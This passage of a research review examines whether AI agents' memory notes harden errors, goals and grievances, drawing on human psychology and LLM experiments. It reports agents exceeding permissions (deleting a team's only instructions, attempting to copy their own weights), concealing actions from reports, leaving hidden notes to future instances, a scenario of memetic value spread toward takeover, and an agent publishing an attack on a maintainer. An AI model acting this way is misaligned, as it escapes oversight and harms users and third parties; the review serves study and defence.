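In the first equation, the agent's error rate rises as its approved records get worse. The second gives the share of newly approved records that will be wrong. Starting from p = 0, repeated substitution gives 28%, 39% and 43%, and settles at 45%. The observed share was 42%. Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that feedback raised the share well above the 28% that lenient grading alone would produce.

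That conclusion depends on the agent having a 32% error rate without feedback, and another of their results casts doubt on this. An agent with no memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If it had graded itself equally leniently, 43% of its approved answers would have been wrong even without a feedback loop. Self-graded memory slightly raised the agent's accuracy, from 52.4% to 54.0%. The bad records probably reduced the benefit of memory, but the match between 45% and 42% is weak evidence that the errors compounded.

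An intervention gives better evidence that the inflated grades did harm. Asadolahi and colleagues withdrew approval from a record if its query crashed, returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the records that failed these checks were wrong. The agent's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9% with no other change.

Asking a stronger model to regrade the memories worked much less well. On the factual questions, the correlation between Claude Haiku 4.5's stored grades and the truth was 0.22. Corrections by GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, the average of three GPT-5.4 models raised it to 0.27, and a checker that looked up outside information raised it to 0.81. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. They tended to approve the same wrong answers as Haiku, so their votes added little. A second model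 that reviewed the web-shop agent's note about the vendor without looking at the log or calling the API would add little for the same reason.

### Stores that replace records

Some stores overwrite old records, which changes the loop's long-run behaviour. Chen and colleagues compare their work with *RoMeRL* (Yang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a memory with a fixed set of entries whose contents the agent updates or replaces. In that memory, the long-run average share of wrong entries doesn't depend on the starting point, like the long-run share of firm notes in the two-state example of repeated rewriting. A store that only adds records has no average that is independent of the starting point, and its early contents can decide which end state it reaches.

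A store that keeps everything and a store of fixed size make different mistakes hard to undo. In a store that keeps everything, each new record matters less than the one before. With 160 records, one more changes the false share by less than a percentage point, so a late correction has little effect. In a store fixed at ten records, each write replaces a tenth of the contents, so late evidence has as much effect as early evidence. But a write can destroy the only true record. If only one of the ten records is true and each write overwrites a record at random, the true one is more likely than not to be gone after seven writes.

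If a store keeps every entry, an agent can at least still find the true ones. In stores that were 90% false, four models reached the right answer only 13% to 23% of the time with a single search. With eight separate searches, the right answer came up at least once in 63% to 75% of cases. An agent that searches several times and gets different answers has a reason to look for outside evidence, even if it can't tell which answer is right.

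Deployed stores often combine the two designs by keeping old records on disk but showing the agent only a limited selection. Chen and colleagues also point to *Belief Memory* (Liao and colleagues, 2026), which stores competing conclusions, each with a probability that changes as observations arrive. The web-shop agent could keep the vendor, the firewall and the time limit as possible explanations instead of committing to one. But if most new observations resulted from the agent's earlier mistake, the probability of the wrong explanation might rise just as the false share does. Chen and colleagues propose testing this with an inexpensive experiment that nobody has yet run.

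## What rereading their own conclusions does to people

People also reread conclusions they wrote down earlier, and psychologists have studied the effects since the 1950s. A person who rereads a note usually remembers something about writing it, so no human experiment exactly matches an agent with a memory file. But experimenters have separately studied several things that an agent's note combines, including the record itself, the reasons given for a conclusion, and the people who might see it.

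### Writing a judgment down

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked students which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but on 24 of the 36 trials the other members of the group all gave the same wrong answer first. Some students wrote down their own judgment before learning the others' answers. The table shows the average number of times students went along with the group's error. Each condition had about a dozen students.

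| What students did before learning the others' answers | Errors when anonymous | Errors when face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and wiped it after each trial | 3.90 | not tested |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet, which they later threw away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing down a judgment helped even when nobody else would see it. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that the pad kept students from misremembering their own judgment after they had seen the others'. It also made them form a judgment before seeing the others', which the condition in the top row did not ensure.

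The unsigned sheet worked much better than the pad. Students could see their answer in both cases when they made their final choice, but only the sheet kept all their earlier answers. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students treated anything in ink as something others might see, but they didn't test this. Signing the sheet didn't help any further.

Commitment made these students more accurate because their first judgments were nearly always right. If a first judgment had been wrong, commitment would have preserved the error. Early concessions also seemed to lead to later ones. Students who began with the harder version of the task, judging the lines from memory, averaged 5.71 errors over both versions, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view.

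### Arguing for a position

A person can also become more convinced of a view by arguing for it. In 1954 Janis and King had people argue for a guess about the future, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. The speakers moved towards the guess more than passive participants did, and they became more confident, according to Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*.

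Higgins and Rholes (1978) found a related effect in "Saying Is Believing". Students read an ambiguous description of a man and then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They slanted the description to suit the reader, and their later memories and impressions of the man took on the same slant. Students who read the description but wrote nothing didn't show this effect.

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the most famous experiment of this kind. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then told the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Those paid $1 to do this later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20. Festinger attributed the difference to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. In his view, $20 was a good enough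 reason to lie but $1 wasn't, so the students paid $1 reduced the conflict by changing their opinion of the tasks.

Later researchers varied students' freedom to refuse instead of their payment. They either ordered students to write an essay against their own view or reminded them that they could refuse. Dissonance theory predicts a larger change of mind in those who felt free to refuse. Lehr and colleagues adapted this kind of experiment for GPT-4o. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees, while a comparison group proposed other topics for the university to look into.

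On a nine-point scale, support for the unpopular policy rose by 1.00 among students who were free to refuse to argue for it and by 0.97 among those who were ordered to, a negligible difference even though the first group felt much freer. Support also rose by 0.47 in the comparison group, so arguing for the policy added about half a point. Vaidis and colleagues modeled their study on an earlier experiment that had reported a very large effect of choice, with only ten people per group.

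*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalysed the same data by how free the students said they had felt. Only essay writers who reported a lot of freedom changed their attitudes. But the experimenters didn't assign that feeling at random, and students who were less opposed to higher fees may have felt freer to begin with. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries on the replication, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) maintained that there are substantial concerns about the method's reliability. GPT-4o's larger shift when it seemed to have a choice resembles the classic human finding more than it resembles the result of the largest test of that finding.

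### Altered records of one's own answers

Choice blindness experiments give people a false record of their own answer, whereas people who write an essay on request know that the view isn't theirs. Johansson, Hall and colleagues introduced the method in 2005 by asking people which of two faces they found more attractive and then secretly swapping the photographs. Most didn't object, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

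Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended choice blindness research to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a clipboard. When participants turned back to the first page, a glued slip of paper had come away, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

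Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued at least once for the opposite of their original view, clearly enough that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were defending. Strong opinions gave only partial protection, since people missed 31% of the reversals even when their original rating was at the end of the scale.

Hall and colleagues revealed the trick straight away, so they couldn't measure lasting effects. Strandberg and colleagues waited a week. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, a tablet moved two of each person's political ratings to the other side of a 100-point scale. Half the participants only read the altered ratings aloud, and the others also explained them. Participants could correct a rating at any time, and corrected about half of the altered ones. The table shows how often people later rated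 the same issue on the opposite side from their original answer.

| Original answer | Experiment 1, same day | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, same day | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row overstates the effect of a false record, because people tended to accept alterations to opinions they held less confidently. Comparing all the altered answers with the unaltered ones is fairer, since the software chose which to alter at random. By that measure, the false record had moved opinions after a week by about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The effect is modest, but it came from a single brief exposure.

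Strandberg and colleagues also report that explaining an accepted answer increased the shift after a week from about 10 points to 20. This effect is uncertain because people who had to explain their ratings also corrected more of the alterations, so the answers that remained in the two groups may not be comparable. Across all altered answers, explaining them made no statistically clear difference in either experiment.

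People may move toward answers they explain even without being deceived. In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues had 145 students explain answers about whether they avoid unpleasant experiences. One group explained answers that the researchers had secretly changed, and another knowingly explained made-up answers. A week later, both groups had moved toward the answers they had explained, with no large difference between them. The change didn't extend to other items on the same questionnaire.

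### How blind people really are

Some participants may notice the switch and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people choosing between pictures, because pupils widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened after a swap whether or not they mentioned it, and some said afterwards that they had noticed swaps they hadn't reported. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice a mismatch but are reluctant to report it. However, their samples were small (64 people in two experiments), and a widened pupil doesn't show that someone could have said what was wrong.

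Other evidence suggests that people partly detect changes to their answers. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that people in Argentina were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't objected to them. Their voting intentions didn't change, whereas those of Swedish voters did in an earlier experiment, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). The Swedish participants detected at most 22% of the altered answers. However, Vogel reports in a doctoral thesis that people continue to miss false feedback even after being told to look for it.

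If many participants did notice, a false belief about their past can't explain all of the change that follows. Olson and colleagues' result suggests that giving reasons for the answer could explain some of it.

Choice blindness is still the closest human counterpart of a misleading note. A source the person has no reason to doubt presents a conclusion as the person's own, without the reasoning behind it, and the person comes up with new reasons. Wang and Koch put language models in the same situation by giving them planted "previous answers." A later session of the web-shop agent is in a similar position if it reads "the vendor's API is unreliable" and has to work out why an earlier session concluded that.

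The main difference between people and agents here is that people keep some memory of what they originally thought. Strandberg and colleagues note that same-day opinions moved about half as far as the false record had, as if people were averaging the record with their memory. An agent without its old logs has only the record, so the human figures could understate the effect on agents. However, the experimenters completely reversed people's answers, while an agent's note more often loses a "may" or a date. Such a small change is probably harder to notice, but it also alters the meaning less.

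### Rumination and expressive writing

Going over a grievance or a low mood repeatedly can make it worse. Susan Nolen-Hoeksema's *Responses to Depression and Their Effects on the Duration of Depressive Episodes* (1991) described rumination as a passive, repeated focus on one's symptoms and their causes and consequences. She and Jannay Morrow had questioned students in California shortly before the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989. Those who had reported a habit of ruminating were more depressed afterwards than other students, even allowing for how depressed they had been before.

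In their later experiments, people who were already low felt worse after eight minutes of thinking about their feelings and better after eight minutes of thinking about neutral things. Neither exercise had much effect on people in an ordinary mood, so rumination seems to amplify an existing mood.

In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002), 600 students each wrote an essay, which a supposed fellow student then insulted. Some hit a punching bag while thinking about this critic, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a control group sat quietly for two minutes. The students could then punish the critic with blasts of noise. Those who had thought about the critic were the angriest and most aggressive, and the control group was the least aggressive. Both punching groups did the same exercise, so the difference in their anger came from what they were thinking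 about.

Yet writing about painful events sometimes helps. In *Confronting a Traumatic Event* (1986), Pennebaker and Beall had students write for 15 minutes on four consecutive days. Compared with students who wrote about trivial topics, those who described both the facts of a trauma and their feelings about it were more upset immediately afterwards, but visited the health centre less often over the next six months.

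The estimated average benefit of expressive writing shrank as evidence accumulated. Smyth's *Written Emotional Expression* (1998), a meta-analysis of 13 studies, put it at nearly half a standard deviation. Frattaroli's *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators* (2006), which covered 146 studies, put it at about 0.15 standard deviations. A 2018 meta-analysis by Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling found no reliable long-term benefit for depressive symptoms.

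People who ruminate return to the same question ("why does this always happen to me?") without new information or an end point. Expressive writing about the same subject lasts a few short sessions, and the writer usually hands in the pages and doesn't reread them. Pennebaker later analyzed the texts and found that people who used more words about causes and insight from one day to the next tended to benefit most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that reaching a new account of the event matters more than expressing the feeling.

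Writing can also turn into rumination. In a 2013 experiment by Sbarra and colleagues on people who had recently separated from a spouse, those still searching for the meaning of the separation did worse after expressive writing than after writing about their daily activities. Rereading a saved note every morning is more like rumination than like Pennebaker's procedure, particularly if the note only restates the complaint.

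### What each explanation requires

Psychologists have offered several explanations for why people's views shift towards what they have said or written. Only some of these explanations could apply to something that has no feelings and no reputation to protect.

| Explanation | Proposed process | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Conflict between a belief and an action is unpleasant, and changing the belief relieves it | Feelings |
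| Reputation | People avoid looking inconsistent, or avoid an awkward objection | An audience, real or imagined |
| Memory distortion | The record changes what people remember of their original view | A record and a separate memory |
| Self-perception | People infer what they think from what they seem to have said | A record they trust |
| Self-persuasion | Producing reasons for a position makes it more convincing | A position to argue for |

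The evidence for the role of feelings is mixed. Students in the replication by Vaidis and colleagues felt more conflicted when they argued against their own view. But among those who were free to refuse, the ones who felt most conflicted were the least favourable to the policy afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort drives the change in opinion. The students described their discomfort only after giving their opinion, so some may already have relieved it.

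An audience clearly matters in some experiments. When Deutsch and Gerard offered anonymous groups a prize for accuracy, members copied the others' mistakes 12.47 times on average, about twice as often as without the prize, and nearly half said they had felt an obligation to the group. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Objecting may have felt less awkward, or an error by the experimenter may have seemed more likely. The second explanation could apply even without an audience, because it depends only on how far people trust the record.

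False records also change memories. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted altered answers later remembered 68% of them in the altered direction, but changed only 19% of their unaltered answers. An agent whose only memory is its files has no separate recollection to distort, but overwriting the original note would have much the same effect.

Self-perception fits the choice blindness results well and doesn't require people to be irrational. Strandberg and colleagues compare it to ordinary updating on evidence, since a record of what you said last week is normally good evidence of what you think. *Depolarizing American voters* gives the same explanation for why voters saw themselves as more open to the other party's candidate after reading false, more moderate versions of their answers. The inference goes wrong only when the record is wrong, or when the person treats evidence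 about their own opinion as evidence about the world. A note saying that the payment vendor is at fault is good evidence that an earlier session suspected the vendor, but much weaker evidence that the suspicion was correct.

Self-persuasion can happen even when people know that the answers they are defending aren't theirs, as the students in Olson and colleagues' experiment did. It could also accumulate in a memory file. If a later session reads the claim about the vendor, writes a paragraph defending it and saves that too, the next session will start with both the claim and an argument for it, even though nobody has checked the vendor's status page.

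## Whether stored plans, goals and grievances harden

A memory file can also contain plans, goals and complaints. Alongside its guess about the API, the web-shop agent might write "move payments away from this vendor" or "the vendor ignored us again". The argument that such entries harden has five steps:

1. A session forms a tentative aim. The agent thinks it might be worth trying another vendor.
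2. The session records the aim. The note reads "move payments away from this vendor".
3. A later session reads the aim as settled. It finds no "might" and no reasons, and assumes that someone made a decision.
4. That session acts on the aim. It moves a tenth of the payments.
5. It records the action as further support. The file now contains "move to new vendor under way", so a third session has a plan and a record of progress to continue.

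Each step is ordinary behaviour for an agent, and nobody has to intend the outcome. Goals are also harder to check than facts. An agent could check the claim that the API is unreliable against the vendor's status page, but no observation can refute an instruction to move payments. The agent would have to find out whether anyone with authority wanted the payments moved, and a short note may not record that.

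### The safety concern

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) describes a dangerous scenario in which an AI that is aligned at first, or schemes only occasionally, becomes a consistent schemer through changes to its long-term memory. "Memetic" in the title refers to ideas that spread by being copied.

In Redwood's example, an AI sometimes notices that it dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare, and it usually responds in some small, short-sighted way. Occasionally, it writes a striking note in a memory bank that people can't read, to make future instances care more about the issue. Over time, this concern could become a value strong enough to motivate taking power over the company, for example by secretly corrupting the training data of future models.

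Redwood also argues that memory favours values that include a desire for long-term influence, because an instance with that desire has a reason to pass its values on, while one that cares only about its current task does not. Values that include this desire may therefore spread even if they are rare at first, and many of them are dangerous.

Tests before release could miss this. If one session in 1,000 wrote such a note, an audit of 100 sessions would have about a 10% chance of seeing one, but the chance of one appearing over 1,000 sessions of real use would be 63%. If all later sessions share the memory, they will all read the note, though they may not adopt it. Redwood adds that auditors could build an artificial memory bank of realistic size and still not reproduce the long history that determines which memories survive.

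Redwood called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. Its scenario also depends partly on memory that people can't read, whereas most of the agents discussed so far keep notes in plain text.

An agent's behaviour could also change without any stored goal. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that new beliefs change how an agent applies the values it already has. For example, an agent that aims to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some AIs count as people, and store that conclusion. It would then apply the same values very differently. Herd also expects that an agent reflecting on its values could settle into a more coherent set. He calls this "value crystallization" and thinks it could be good or bad for alignment.

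### Scheming and plain mistakes

A hardened aim counts as scheming only if the agent hides it from its developers or users. If the web-shop agent wrongly believes that the owner decided to change vendors, moves the payments and reports the change, it has made a mistake and will stop when the owner corrects it.

It would be scheming if the agent knew that the owner objected, left the change out of its reports and worded its note so that later sessions would carry on. The payment logs could look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to know what the agent reported, whether it behaved differently when it expected someone to check, and what it did after a correction.

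One session could also write a note to get around the owner, and the next session could follow it in good faith.

### Direct tests of stored goals

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, built 20 scenarios in which a first session has a harmful or unwanted goal but lacks the means to achieve it. In one, a coding agent believed that a folder was a security threat and should be deleted, but it had only read-only tools and the ability to write notes to its memory. A second session then started with a neutral system prompt, an unrelated task and permission to delete files. The second agent read the note and deleted the folder, which was the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

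The researchers created the first session's goal with a system prompt. When the prompt stated the goal explicitly, the second session carried it out in 58% of runs, averaged over ten models. When the prompt described only what the agent valued, the average was 18%, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate with explicit goals, at 21%, and a rate of 13% with values alone. In control runs with a neutral prompt in both sessions, no model pursued the goal.

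These rates don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because an automatic search had selected prompts that produced the behaviour. Das and colleagues claim only that it can happen. Some of the prompts about values also came close to suggesting the method. In one, the agent read that it kept "working notes on what an environment permits".

The first session also held its goal firmly from the start, so the basic experiment tests whether a later session inherits a goal, not whether a tentative goal gets firmer. In a longer version, up to 100 unrelated sessions ran between the first session and the last, and each could add notes but not delete any. Memory grew substantially in eight of the ten combinations of model and scenario. In five of those eight, the last session still acted on the goal at close to the highest possible rate.

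The goal faded in the other three. In one, the eleventh session added a warning that the instruction was a "rogue persistence attempt". In another, the first intermediate session checked the instruction against its environment and flagged it as suspicious. A memory file can therefore preserve a session's doubts as well as its goals. In the third, no session rejected the goal, but the note ended up buried under about 59KB of other text.

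The note didn't have to come from the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to copy its own weights to an outside machine in one of eight runs when an earlier GPT-5.6 Sol session had written the note, and in five of eight when GPT-5 Mini had. When the researchers planted notes directly, most of the successor models in such pairs almost always acted on them, so the outcome depended mainly on whether the first session wrote a suitable note. This suggests that the successors responded more to finding an instruction in trusted memory than to whether their own model had written it.

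It is less clear whether the second sessions were scheming. According to a judge model, 53% of those that carried out the goal didn't reveal this in their visible output, which is worrying. But the second sessions also attempted the action in 32% of replays in which it was impossible, likely to be detected or irrelevant to the task, compared with 72% when there was a real opportunity. A careful schemer would have waited for a real opportunity, so the results look more like agents following a note too literally, although leaving the action out of a report has the same effect on a user whatever the reason.

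Other reports come from outside this experiment. Das and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which describes an early version leaving "hidden notes to future instances of itself". They also cite OpenAI reports of models adding unauthorised instructions to their own compaction summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. In July 2026, agents in separate test runs at OpenAI left notes for each other in an internal package registry, and later agents built on those notes.

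The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to Das and colleagues, misaligned goals lasted through several compactions in that test. These cases show that models sometimes write such notes and that aims can survive a change of context, but not that rereading made a tentative aim firmer.

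### How much of the argument has been tested

Researchers have tested more of the five steps for facts than for goals. Besides the experiments on hedges and self-feeding stores, *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tracked false content that an OpenClaw-type agent picked up while working in the background. Once in long-term memory, this content influenced answers in new sessions in 18% to 76% of cases, depending on how the agent was prompted to save it.

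| Step | Facts | Preferences | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a tentative version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved unverified guesses as lessons | A user's passing request usually supplies it | A prompt supplied the goal |
| Recording it | Memory products removed the hedges from a user's remarks | 93% of notes were broader than the request | Many first sessions wrote the goal down |
| Reading it as settled | Models trusted unhedged notes far more than hedged ones | Agents applied notes from coding chores to unrelated tasks | Some sessions followed the goal and others flagged it |
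| Acting on it | Models approved 81% of improper requests because of a false note | Sonnet 4.6's unsafe actions rose from 0.4% to 79% | 18% or 58% of runs, depending on the first prompt |
| Counting the action as support | Stores filled up with repetitions of a false figure | No direct test | No direct test |

The results in each column come from different experiments, so nobody has followed a single fact, preference or goal through all five steps. For goals, evidence is missing for the first and last steps, which would turn a tentative aim into a commitment. The nearest evidence for the last step is that agents can rederive rules from old logs after an operator deletes those rules, but this evidence is only suggestive and concerns working methods rather than goals.

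### When past actions encourage more of the same

If recorded actions do count as support, an agent should be more likely to continue a course of action when its context contains earlier steps in that direction. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to consider the environment. The two aims required different stocks. If A is the amount in stocks that fit the assigned goal, B the amount in the others and T the total budget, then

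drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T

A fund with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.3.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted under the pressure, while all the newer models, including Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, stayed at or near zero drift. The researchers then had the newer models continue the record of a drifted GPT-4o-mini run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly increased the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, so a model that resisted direct pressure could still go wrong when continuing a bad record.

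In another version, the fund was supposed to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. The new models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch should have happened. Most identified profit as the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the environmental stocks the fund already held. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps.

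Menon and colleagues count the unsold stocks as drift because the prompt required the agent to use the whole budget, but they could also be the result of simple inertia. In the web shop, a session that dropped the plan to change vendors might process new payments correctly and still leave the earlier ones where they were. The abandoned plan would still have effects, and the next session might take them as a sign that the plan was still in force.

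The goal-reversal test was the most relevant to an agent's own history. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions. The same model continued for ten more steps with its earlier actions in the context. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did. Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch.

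Menon and colleagues ran this test because models might be influenced more by their own messages than by another model's. However, they didn't run the same reversal with another model's history, so the result can't show whether authorship mattered. The models that failed may not have noticed that the prompt had changed, and the stakeholder messages were now pushing them back towards profit.

The effect also depended on the task. Most agents recovered from a bad record when they had to prioritize patients in a simulated emergency room, perhaps because this task was simpler. Newer models are now in use, and a two-line note sets a much weaker pattern than 30 steps of trades. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a detailed log of a half-finished plan would make some models more likely to finish it.

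### Beliefs that shift with what a model reads

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured changes in opinions rather than actions. They asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model used a persuasion technique, such as presenting relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its stated position in up to 72.7% of cases.

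Reading alone could also shift opinions. Grok 4 changed its answer to 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures, and the models' answers tended to move towards the politics of the text. When models did their own research on the same topics, their stated positions changed less, in 1.7% to 10.8% of cases. The researchers think this is because research agents work from short excerpts and summaries. If so, short notes may shift opinions less than full transcripts do, although in the experiments with notes about permissions, short notes changed actions more than full transcripts did.

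The models' tool choices also changed, but not always along with their opinions. Under persuasion, stated opinions changed within a few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Someone who monitored an agent only by asking for its views might therefore miss a later change in its behaviour.

Geng, Chen and colleagues measured everything immediately, while the debate or text was still in the context, and didn't test how long the changes lasted. A fresh session should undo them unless the agent writes its new opinion in a note. These results are evidence that a tentative aim could form during ordinary reading.

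### Hostility in repeated games

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest controlled test of a grievance. Copies of the same model played games of up to 500 rounds in which each could cooperate or take advantage of the others. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see. Seven models played four games, and in 18 of the 28 combinations, cooperation declined as the visible history got longer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

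Liu and colleagues attribute this to a cycle of retaliation. One uncooperative move provokes another, and a long history keeps both visible for many rounds. When the researchers replaced the history with an equally long record of invented cooperative moves, much of the cooperation returned, so the loss of cooperation was largely due to the record's content.

"Grudge" may still be the wrong word, because the models' written reasoning changed more because they mentioned future benefits less often than because they grew more suspicious. Training Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one game raised its cooperation in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points with the longest history. The players also read accurate records of past moves, so their distrust may have been no stronger than the evidence warranted. An agent's note about a grievance would usually give its own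 interpretation without the full list of moves, and no player in this experiment wrote or reread such a note.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. Willison (2026) reported that the agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

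Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the agent's post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The post could look like a stored grievance, since the agent had a memory, an identity file it could edit and a blog where it wrote about its work.

The operator later came forward anonymously and published the agent's identity file, SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions included "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down". Others were to support free speech and not to be an "asshole". The file ended with an invitation for the agent to update it as the agent learned who it was. Nothing in the file concerned Shambaugh, matplotlib or any earlier rejection.

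The operator had also told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often and manage its own schedule. Most of the operator's messages were short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, and said their only response to complaints about it was to tell the agent "you should act more professional".

The case doesn't establish an entrenched grievance. The agent was active on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, for 59 hours without a long break. Shambaugh found that it published the attack eight hours into this period, and that the rejected code, the attack and a later apology all fell within it. The hostility could therefore have arisen from the rejection itself, without a stored complaint. The activity records don't show how many sessions the agent ran or which notes it read in them.

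The agent's later behaviour also counts against hardening. It apologised and made no further attacks, although it kept submitting code to other projects and the original post stayed online. If its grievance had been hardening, it should have become more hostile even without a new provocation.

The agent's general combativeness may still have built up in memory. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had entered the file, and the agent could have written them. But no earlier versions of the file are available. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. He thought the operator had most likely written several of the lines and the agent had added or changed others.

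404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports a similar case, in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the editors who had banned it. Both cases suggest that agents can produce resentful text after a rejection, perhaps because people often write that way in the same situation. To show that stored grievances harden, an investigator would need dated versions of the memory files and evidence that reading them made the agent more hostile in later sessions.

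### What could stop an aim from hardening

Training is one safeguard, because every session starts from the same weights. An aim that conflicts with the model's training has to overcome that training each time, and some aims fail to, as when sessions flagged the planted goals. But in the experiments by Das and colleagues, many second sessions followed the note despite ordinary training and neutral prompts. Training probably helps most when an aim is plainly wrong. "Move payments away from this vendor" looks like a normal business decision, so a new session has little reason to resist it.

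Users can also correct notes, at least those in plain text. Redwood points out that developers can reset an AI that began well to its original state, and suggests having a copy without access to the shared memories monitor the AI's actions. These measures require someone's attention, which MJ Rathbun's operator mostly didn't give.

Automatic screening only partly replaces that attention. On one set of scenarios with explicit goals, having Claude Opus 4.8 check each note before the software saved it reduced successful runs from 71% to 34%. It had trouble catching notes worded as ordinary policies or lessons. Removing the memory tools still left a rate of 11%, because agents wrote their goals in other files and some later sessions found them.

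Newer models also tend to discount positions labelled as their own. This protects them less from stored plans, because people and agents usually write plans as instructions, and GPT-5.4 still adopted most of the positions it was told to consider.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found stronger resistance when they gave one agent in a team of six an idea to spread and checked whether the others endorsed it in their memory files. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 never adopted the idea that AI should dominate humans, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes did. Agents with their own task were harder to influence than idle ones, and a short warning in the system prompt protected agents almost completely.

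A similar warning might help with an agent's own notes, but it would have to cover text that looks much less suspicious than the ideas in that experiment, which spread by persuasion, often in strange language about consciousness and resonance. Das and colleagues argue that a goal in memory is harder to defend against because the agent treats it in the next session as trusted information from earlier work. An agent that has learned to reject manifestos may still follow a plain memory entry about payment vendors.

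## Whether harmless commitments persist as readily as harmful ones

The experiments on stored goals used harmful or unwanted ones, but an agent can also record good intentions. The web-shop agent might write "ask the owner before changing payment settings". If rereading a note strengthens an agent's commitment to it regardless of content, it should strengthen this commitment too, and memory could help keep the agent honest and cautious across sessions. But if harmful commitments last longer than harmless ones, an agent that wrote equal numbers of both would still get worse over time.

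### A fair comparison

A fair test would use pairs of notes that differ only in whether acting on them does harm, such as these:

- "Always ask Dana before issuing a refund above $200."
- "Never ask Dana before issuing a refund above $200."

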